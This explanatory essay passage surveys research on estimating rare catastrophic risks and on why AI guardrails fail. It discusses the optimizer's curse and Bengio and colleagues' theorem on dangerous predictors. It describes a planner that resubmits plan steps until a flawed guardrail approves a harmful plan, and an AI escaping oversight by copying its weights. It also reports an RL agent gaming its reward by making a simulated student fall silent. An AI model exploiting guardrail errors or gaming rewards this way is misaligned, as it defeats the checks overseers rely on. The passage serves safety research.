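The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did this work, has since concentrated on methods that reason from a network's structure. Its *Competing with sampling* explains the appeal with a simple case. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of the catastrophe is then 10^-18, and estimating it by sampling would take about 10^18 runs. A system that knows the structure can estimate each condition's probability separately, with about three million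 runs in all, and multiply the results.

The estimate of 10^-18 holds only if the three conditions are independent. If one unusual input in a billion triggers all three together, the real probability is about 10^-9, a billion times higher. Three million runs would probably contain no such input, so the system would have to learn about it from the network's structure.

The center's main conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that such reasoning can always do at least as well as sampling in the same amount of time, given a suitable explanation of how the network works. The explanation could be as long as the network itself and no easier for a person to read. The center expects finding it to take about as much computing as training the network.

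The best evidence so far comes from *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). (The 2024 study was by Gabriel Wu.) The algorithm starts from a statistical description of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes that description, without running any input through the network. The simplest description contains averages and variances. More detailed ones add cumulants, numbers that describe how different parts of the network vary together and how far their activity departs from a bell curve.

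In one test, the researchers estimated how often an internal value would exceed a high threshold in networks with random weights and four hidden layers, each 256 units wide. Plain sampling could draw 5,695 samples with a similar amount of computing, so it does worse than always estimating zero when the probability is below 1 in 5,695. The algorithm's typical error was under 30% for probabilities a hundred times lower, around 1 in 570,000. It outperformed every other method they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower than sampling's limit.

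Wu and colleagues hope to use such estimates in training. Ordinary training corrects a network only on the cases it samples, so the network may never learn to avoid a dangerous event that doesn't come up in the samples. If training used a calculated probability of the event, the network could learn to avoid it anyway. In a small demonstration where one network learned to copy another, training on calculated estimates worked but was slightly less efficient than the usual method.

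These results are far from applying to real AI systems. The algorithm's guarantees cover only networks with random weights. With eight hidden layers, its most detailed version did worse than sampling at the width tested. In a random network, a rare output comes from many small effects adding up, which averages and cumulants describe well. But a trained network might react to one specific phrase, which a general statistical description could easily leave out. Wu and colleagues think that estimates for trained networks, and for networks designed to deceive the estimator, will probably require information about how the weights were produced.

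The Alignment Research Center has also opened a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, its larger plan is to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. The plan requires an estimator that stays accurate under adversarial pressure, since otherwise training could lower the estimate without lowering the risk.

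### Why a hurried reasoner should imagine disasters

A person choosing an action can't run three million simulations either. In their argument for deciding from a single sample, described earlier, Vul and colleagues treated every mistake as equally bad. In *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018) ask what a reasoner with little time should do when some mistakes are worse than others.

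Someone who decided whether to play Russian roulette by imagining outcomes in proportion to their probability would have to imagine 51 of them to be 99.99% sure of declining. For a one-in-a-million disaster, such as a fatal motorcycle accident, they would have to imagine almost 700,000 just to have an even chance of considering it. People evidently avoid many such risks without thinking for that long.

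Lieder and colleagues propose that people do something like importance sampling. They derive the best distribution to sample from when the aim is to estimate an action's value with as little random variation as possible. An outcome o should come to mind with a frequency proportional to

p(o) × |u(o) − E|

where p(o) is its probability, u(o) is what the person would gain or lose, and E is the expected value of the action. An outcome therefore deserves attention if it is likely or if it is extreme. When an action has only two possible outcomes, the formula always gives each of them half the samples. In the 95-to-5 example, the person should imagine the disaster half the time, and the same would hold if its probability were one in a million.

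The person then has to give each imagined disaster less weight, to correct for how often it came to mind. The effect on decisions is large even with five samples. Someone who samples in proportion to probability will miss the 5% disaster 77% of the time and act, but someone who imagines it half the time and weights the samples correctly will act only if all five are safe, which happens 3% of the time.

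Oversampling disasters causes some unnecessary caution. Suppose the disaster has a probability of only 0.5%, so that acting is worth +0.495 on average. Someone who draws five samples in proportion to probability will rightly act more than 97% of the time. If each sample instead has a 50% chance of being the disaster, they will wrongly refuse about 19% of the time, because four or five disasters out of five outweigh the rest. Lieder and colleagues accept this bias because the estimates would otherwise vary so much that decisions would be worse overall. More samples reduce the bias.

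The formula is partly circular, since E is the value the person is trying to estimate. Lieder and colleagues suggest that memory provides a substitute for E. In their model, an event leaves a stronger trace the further it was from what the person had come to expect, and stronger traces come to mind more often. This fits evidence that people remember extreme events better than equally frequent moderate ones and overestimate how often the extreme ones happen.

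*Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, however, reviews experiments in which people choose repeatedly and learn from the results, and reports that they consistently choose as if they gave rare events too little weight. These experiments mostly studied rarity separately from extremity, so they don't refute the model, but they suggest that people are not always cautious about rare disasters.

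The formula can guide the design of an AI system regardless of how people behave, but the system needs a source of possible disasters to consider. Memory can supply only accidents that have already happened. For a new kind of catastrophe, the system would have to construct an example from its world model before it could give that example extra attention.

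## Whether errors of inference stay scattered or combine into harm

Any practical guardrail will misjudge some risks. If its mistakes were random, most would do little damage, because few would concern an action that anyone was about to take. But a planner that searches for the best-looking action may tend to find actions whose risks the guardrail has misjudged. Some researchers counter that great harm requires many mistakes that fit together, which hardly ever happens by chance. Bengio has contributed to both arguments.

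### How a search selects errors

Suppose a planner compares 100 equally good actions. Its estimate of each action's value is right on average but includes some random error. The planner has then usually overrated the action with the highest estimate. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest estimate is too high by about 2.5 standard deviations on average.

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) find that the chosen action's estimated value exceeds its true value by an average of 0.85 standard deviations when there are three equally good actions, and 1.54 when there are ten. For thirty, the figure is about two, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Smith and Winkler define an action's true value as the one that an analysis with unlimited time, money and computing power would give. The curse therefore affects even a planner with a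 perfect world model, whose only errors come from inference.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Let V be an estimate and v a true value, and compare the chosen action c with the truly best action b:

V_c − v_c ≥ V_c − v_b ≥ V_b − v_b

The first step holds because no true value is above v_b, and the second because no estimate is above V_c. The last quantity averages zero because the estimate for any fixed action is right on average, so the planner's excess, V_c − v_c, must average at least zero. This result holds even if the errors are not normally distributed or independent.

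The same thing happens in reverse when a planner looks for the lowest estimated harm. Suppose 100 plans each carry a true risk of 1%, and a guardrail blocks any plan whose estimated risk is above 1 in 10,000. Its estimates are typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). A plan picked at random has a 2.3% chance of getting through, but the chance that at least one of the 100 gets through is 90%, and the planner will then choose one that does. The lowest estimate will typically be about 1 in 32,000, more than 300 times too low.

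The curse is weaker when some actions really are better than others, though not by as much as Smith and Winkler first reported. They simulated three actions whose true values were one standard deviation apart. The best action had the highest estimate 73% of the time, and they reported an average excess of 0.22 standard deviations. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected that figure to 0.54 because of a mistake in the simulation.

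In the guardrail example, if one plan with a true risk of one in a million is added to the 100 dangerous plans, the planner picks it about nine times out of ten. With a million dangerous plans, it picks the safe one only about one time in five, so a more thorough search can lead to a worse choice.

Smith and Winkler recommend treating each estimate sceptically by combining it with a prior. Designers who knew that plans of this kind nearly always have a risk of around 1% would regard an estimate of 1 in 32,000 as mostly luck. Choosing by the adjusted estimates removes the optimizer's curse if the prior and the assumed size of the errors are right. Ben-Haim asks where these probabilities are supposed to come from. A guardrail's designers would need to know how large its errors are on the plans a search finds, which may look nothing like the plans they tested.

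### An agent trained against an imitator

Developers often fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for straying from a base model that predicts human text. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the fine-tuned model's behaviour from the base model's, so it is large when the fine-tuned model does things to which the base model assigns very low probability. Developers hope this will keep the fine-tuned model from doing anything a trusted person would never do.

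*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that this hope can fail because the base model only predicts the person, and a careful predictor can't rule much out in an unfamiliar situation. The paper analyses an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computer program that might describe the person's behaviour and halves a program's prior weight for each extra bit of length.

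For each such program, another behaves identically until some event that has never happened, and from then on pursues the agent's reward. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the altered program has about a millionth of the original's weight. The data so far can't reduce that ratio, because both programs have made the same predictions. An agent can wait for the event and then follow the altered program. Its total penalty is at most about 20 bits, however long it follows that program.

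More training data helps very little. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as more events happen, the simplest event that has not yet happened gets more complex extremely slowly.

One experiment tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, a language model. An agent played a teacher, the base model played the student, and the agent received more reward when an automatic rater scored the student's replies as more positive. The agent's total divergence from the base model was limited over the whole conversation. With a limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the rater scored each silence as neutral, which gave the agent half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came in the agent's first few replies, because after those the base model also predicted silence.

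With a budget of 10 nats, the agent managed this only some of the time. That budget roughly corresponds to behaviour the base model would produce once in 22,000 conversations, and the researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would behave this way. GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts and rated the base model's teacher above the 20-nat agent in 89% of them.

Cohen and colleagues say that their models and training were too weak to test the theory directly, and the result, a silent teacher, is not a catastrophe. Their theorem also doesn't involve an inference error, since the ideal imitator has the exact posterior and its uncertainty is reasonable. But the theorem shows that an optimizer can regularly act in ways that ordinary sampling would hardly ever produce. Errors of approximate inference would give the optimizer more such actions to choose from.

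Their remedy gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis on a shortlist of plausible ones assigns to it. The shortlist is the same kind used for the cautious harm bound described earlier. Where the hypotheses disagree, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the agent asks a person for help. How to approximate this for a real language model is an open question. A group of networks might do it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend that for catastrophic risks without a strong argument that the group covers every relevant mode. Like the harm bound, the remedy can't allow for a hypothesis that inference has missed.

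### Great harm as a pattern of errors

In the 2026 paper on honest predictors, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues consider harms such as an AI system escaping human oversight or concentrating resources in one actor's hands. They expect such harms to take a long series of steps, each of which a guardrail would have to judge safe. For the guardrail to approve them all, the predictor behind it would need to understate harm on many queries, in ways that fit together. The researchers argue that such predictors are very rare among all the possible ones, and that training won't find one without a signal that shows when it is getting closer.

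They therefore propose consequence-invariant training, which may use a fixed dataset and a prior, but never the effects that the predictor's answers have on the world. For example, it can penalize a predictor for giving the wrong probability of a market crash, but can't reward one because its forecasts prevented a crash. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes, as well as subtler feedback such as choosing between saved versions of a network by how well they did after release.

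The intuition in *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, is that the network starts with random weights and no coherent goals, and its target is an idealized scientist who only wants to understand the world, so the danger is that it acquires goals somewhere in between.

Some forecasts influence the events they predict. A forecast of a bank run may cause one, so a predictor could become more accurate by making its own forecasts come true. To avoid rewarding this, the designers would ask during training only what would happen *if* the predictor gave a certain answer. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate replies to such counterfactual questions is still an open problem.

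### The theorem and its two numbers

The guardrail in the 2026 paper withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount. (The log-odds of an event with probability p are the logarithm of its odds, p/(1 − p).) A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than a safety limit, compared with never answering. This increase is defined under the exact posterior, so it may differ from the increase in the real world.

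Bengio and colleagues sort all possible predictors into bands by their training loss, which measures how far they are from the exact posterior. They then prove that

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

In each band, some fraction of randomly initialized networks is dangerous, and R_shell is the largest of these fractions. C_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which training can increase the fraction in any band. If R_shell is one in a trillion and C_bad is a thousand, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion.

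At any stage of training, the dangerous fraction in each band is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability is an average of these fractions, weighted by how likely the network is to be in each band, so it can't exceed that limit either.

It is harder to show that the two numbers are small, and Bengio and colleagues offer arguments for this but no proof. The theorem assumes only that C_bad is finite. They expect it to be small because consequence-invariant training does not directly favour dangerous predictors, although such predictors might happen to share some feature that training does favour.

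The argument about R_shell is geometric. Suppose a predictor answers 10,000 queries, and a harmful plan depends on its answers to 100 of them. If its errors are equally likely to point in any direction in a 10,000-dimensional space, the errors in those 100 answers will make up about 1% of the total squared error. The chance that they make up 5% or more is below 10^-89.

A trained network's errors are unlikely to be so evenly spread. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous predictors may not be rare if the harmful errors hardly affect the loss. They also say neither number can be computed directly in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors in one band would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not confirm it. Sampling is especially hard in the low-loss bands, which matter most, because a randomly initialized network almost never has a low loss.

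### Independent errors and shared causes

Bengio and colleagues give the example of a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to harm 100 users, with 100 critical turns of conversation each, the guardrail would have to make 10,000 errors. If it had a 1% chance of making the necessary error on each turn, independently of the others, the chance of all 10,000 errors would be 10^-20,000. They add that this is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence.

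The illustration depends almost entirely on the errors being independent, as a smaller case shows. Suppose a catastrophe requires a guardrail to understate harm 50 times, and each understatement has a 10% chance of happening.

| How the errors arise | Chance of any one error | Chance of all 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independently | 10% | 10^-50 |
| One network in 100 has a blind spot that makes each error 90% likely | 10% | About 1 in 19,000 |
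| All 50 have a single shared cause | 10% | 10% |

In the middle row, the correlation between any two errors is only about 0.07. Testers who checked queries one at a time would find the same 10% error rate in all three cases.

The theorem still holds when errors share causes, because R_shell is the actual fraction of dangerous networks, however their errors arise. But shared causes may make R_shell too large for the bound to be reassuring.

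Some of the evidence above suggests that shared causes are common. KataGo misjudged many positions because it couldn't evaluate rings correctly, and the robot predictors in Cao and Bansal's simulation all failed to predict the same collision. A missing mode is also a shared cause. A guardrail that has dropped the hypothesis that corrosion causes both faults will understate the risk for every corroded valve in the plant.

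Bengio and colleagues reply that training penalizes inconsistent answers and must give substantial weight to questions about safety, so a coordinated pattern of errors should raise the loss. This is a good reply to the worry that a predictor gives its users one answer and the guardrail another. It is less convincing about a missing hypothesis, because a predictor that never accounts for corrosion can give consistent but wrong answers about fifty valves.

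Correlation between errors, however, reduces the optimizer's curse. In Smith and Winkler's example, two actions are equally good, and the estimate for each is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the planner picks that action. If the errors always match, the chosen estimate is too high only half the time and is right on average. Similarly, a guardrail that understates every risk by the same factor still ranks plans correctly, though it lets too many through. So although independent errors are unlikely to form a harmful pattern by chance, a planner can exploit them more easily.

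### When a planner chooses the queries

The figure of 10^-50 applies to a plan fixed in advance, but a planner can try alternatives. Suppose a harmful plan has 50 steps, there are 100 ways to carry out each step, and the guardrail wrongly approves each way with a probability of 10%, independently of the rest. The chance that it approves at least one way for a given step is 99.997%, so the chance that the planner can get all 50 steps approved is about 99.9%.

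The guardrail's errors are as scattered as before, but the planner has selected the ones that combine into harm. It can do this without aiming for harm. It might pursue the plan because the plan is fast or profitable, and keep revising each step until the guardrail accepts it.

Bengio and colleagues exclude this situation from their argument, which doesn't cover adversarial queries or the safety of agents built on the predictor. But the situation matters for the wider design of Scientist AI, in which a generator produces ideas and an estimator assigns probabilities. Fornasiere and colleagues say that the generator need not meet the same safety standards as the estimator, because the estimator checks its work. They compare the two to an untrusted prover and a trusted verifier. The comparison works if the verifier almost never accepts a false proof, however many the prover submits. An estimator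 that wrongly approves a tenth of harmful proposals gives much less protection against a generator that can keep submitting new ones.

### What the theorem concedes

Bengio and colleagues also exclude harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes due to a lack of data or computing power, from deliberate misuse, and from the interaction of several predictors. The theorem doesn't establish whether the exact posterior accounts for the relevant hazards.

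Even a guardrail that used the exact posterior might not be safe enough, because many small risks can add up. If 5,000 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.001, and the increases added together, the odds would rise about 148-fold. The probability of a harm would then rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.5%. Bengio and colleagues say that designers must check or assume that the total stays within the safety limit.

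The exclusion of honest mistakes is a large concession for anyone worried about a single wrong answer, because one wrong approval is enough to open the valve. The theorem would still apply if designers chose "the valve explodes" as the harm, but R_shell would then be at least the fraction of networks that make one particular mistake, and the bound would be useless if that fraction were 10%. For such mistakes, the paper relies on conservative margins and on withholding answers when uncertainty is large, but neither helps when the network is confidently wrong.

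The paper therefore mainly answers the fear that a predictor will develop harmful goals. It leaves Bengio's earlier worry about missing modes largely unresolved. How much this matters depends on how many catastrophes require only one mistake. One of the paper's examples of escaping oversight is an AI system copying its weights to an external server. A single approved command might be enough for that, although keeping the copy running would probably take many more steps.

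### Measuring whether errors go together

Researchers could test much of this by measuring how a guardrail's errors correlate across related queries, first on a fixed set and then on queries that a planner chooses. They would need an environment small enough for exact calculation, and groups of queries that share a hidden cause, such as fifty valves exposed to the same corrosion.

If one guardrail network in 100 has a blind spot, it would take training about 300 networks to have a 95% chance of including at least one that does. Changing only the random starting weights might not be enough, because a training method can give every network the same weakness. KataGo, for example, remained vulnerable to ring attacks even with a different type of network.

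The results would also show which precautions are worth taking. If errors on related queries were nearly independent, developers could make the system much safer by limiting how often a planner may revise a rejected step. In the 50-step example, allowing ten alternatives per step instead of 100 would reduce the planner's chance of getting the whole plan approved from 99.9% to about one in two billion. If all the errors had the same cause, the limit would achieve nothing, because the guardrail would have a 10% chance of approving the whole plan at the first attempt.
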